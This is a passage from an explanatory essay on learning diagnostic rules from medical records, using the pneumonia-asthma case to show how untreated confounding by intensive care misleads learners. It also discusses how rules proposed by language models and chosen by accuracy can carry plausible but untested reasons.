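The table also supports a more useful rule. Intensive care lowers the death rate by 25 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 9 points for the others, so asthma is a reason to admit a patient. Causal rule learning is meant to find rules like this, which give the effect of an action and not just the expected outcome. Angelino and colleagues mention earlier work by Wang and Rudin that adapts rule lists for this purpose.

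None of the original researchers' 46 findings recorded whether a patient went to intensive care, so no program could have made this comparison from them. Such a learner also has to assume that patients in the two kinds of care were otherwise alike, or that the records contain whatever made them different. But hospitals would send patients without asthma to intensive care mainly when they were very ill. Their death rate there could easily exceed that of the asthma patients, and asthma would again look protective.

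The 1997 study included a method for discovering causes. It tests which findings are still related when others are held constant, and uses the results to draw diagrams of possible causes. Some of the diagrams indicated that a variable missing from the database influenced the findings, but the method could not identify it. Because the researchers only wanted to predict deaths, they used the diagrams to choose nine findings for a logistic regression and did not pursue the causal question.

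Even a system that successfully learned causes from data would not fully justify the rule. It could show that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous when care is equal, which would change the rule from an empirical association to what Clancey called a complication, a link whose direction is known but whose details are not. Physiology would still have to supply the mechanism, which is that an infection is harder to survive when the airways are already inflamed and narrow.

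### Rules proposed by language models

A language model can write reasons for existing rules and also propose new ones. It can draw on medical texts that already contain the causes, so a learning program could take candidate rules from it, each with a reason, and use patient records to choose among them.

Choosing rules by accuracy would defeat the purpose in the asthma case. Suppose the language model generates a rule that asthma raises the risk of death because the airways are already inflamed. This rule would not fit the pneumonia records, so the program would discard it. Suppose the model also generates a rule that asthma lowers the risk because many patients already take drugs that reduce lung inflammation. This rule would fit the records, so the program would keep it, along with its plausible but untested reason. That reason would still be after-the-fact, even though it was written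 before the choice, because it played no part in the choice.

To test the reason, someone has to work out what else should be true if it is correct. If the drugs protect asthma patients, these patients should die less often than others even in ordinary care, whereas if intensive care explains the pattern, they should die more often in ordinary care. In the invented table, 30% of asthma patients in ordinary care died, compared with 12% of the others, which counts against the drug explanation. This check needs treatment records, which the Pittsburgh researchers lacked, and someone has to devise a new check for each rule.
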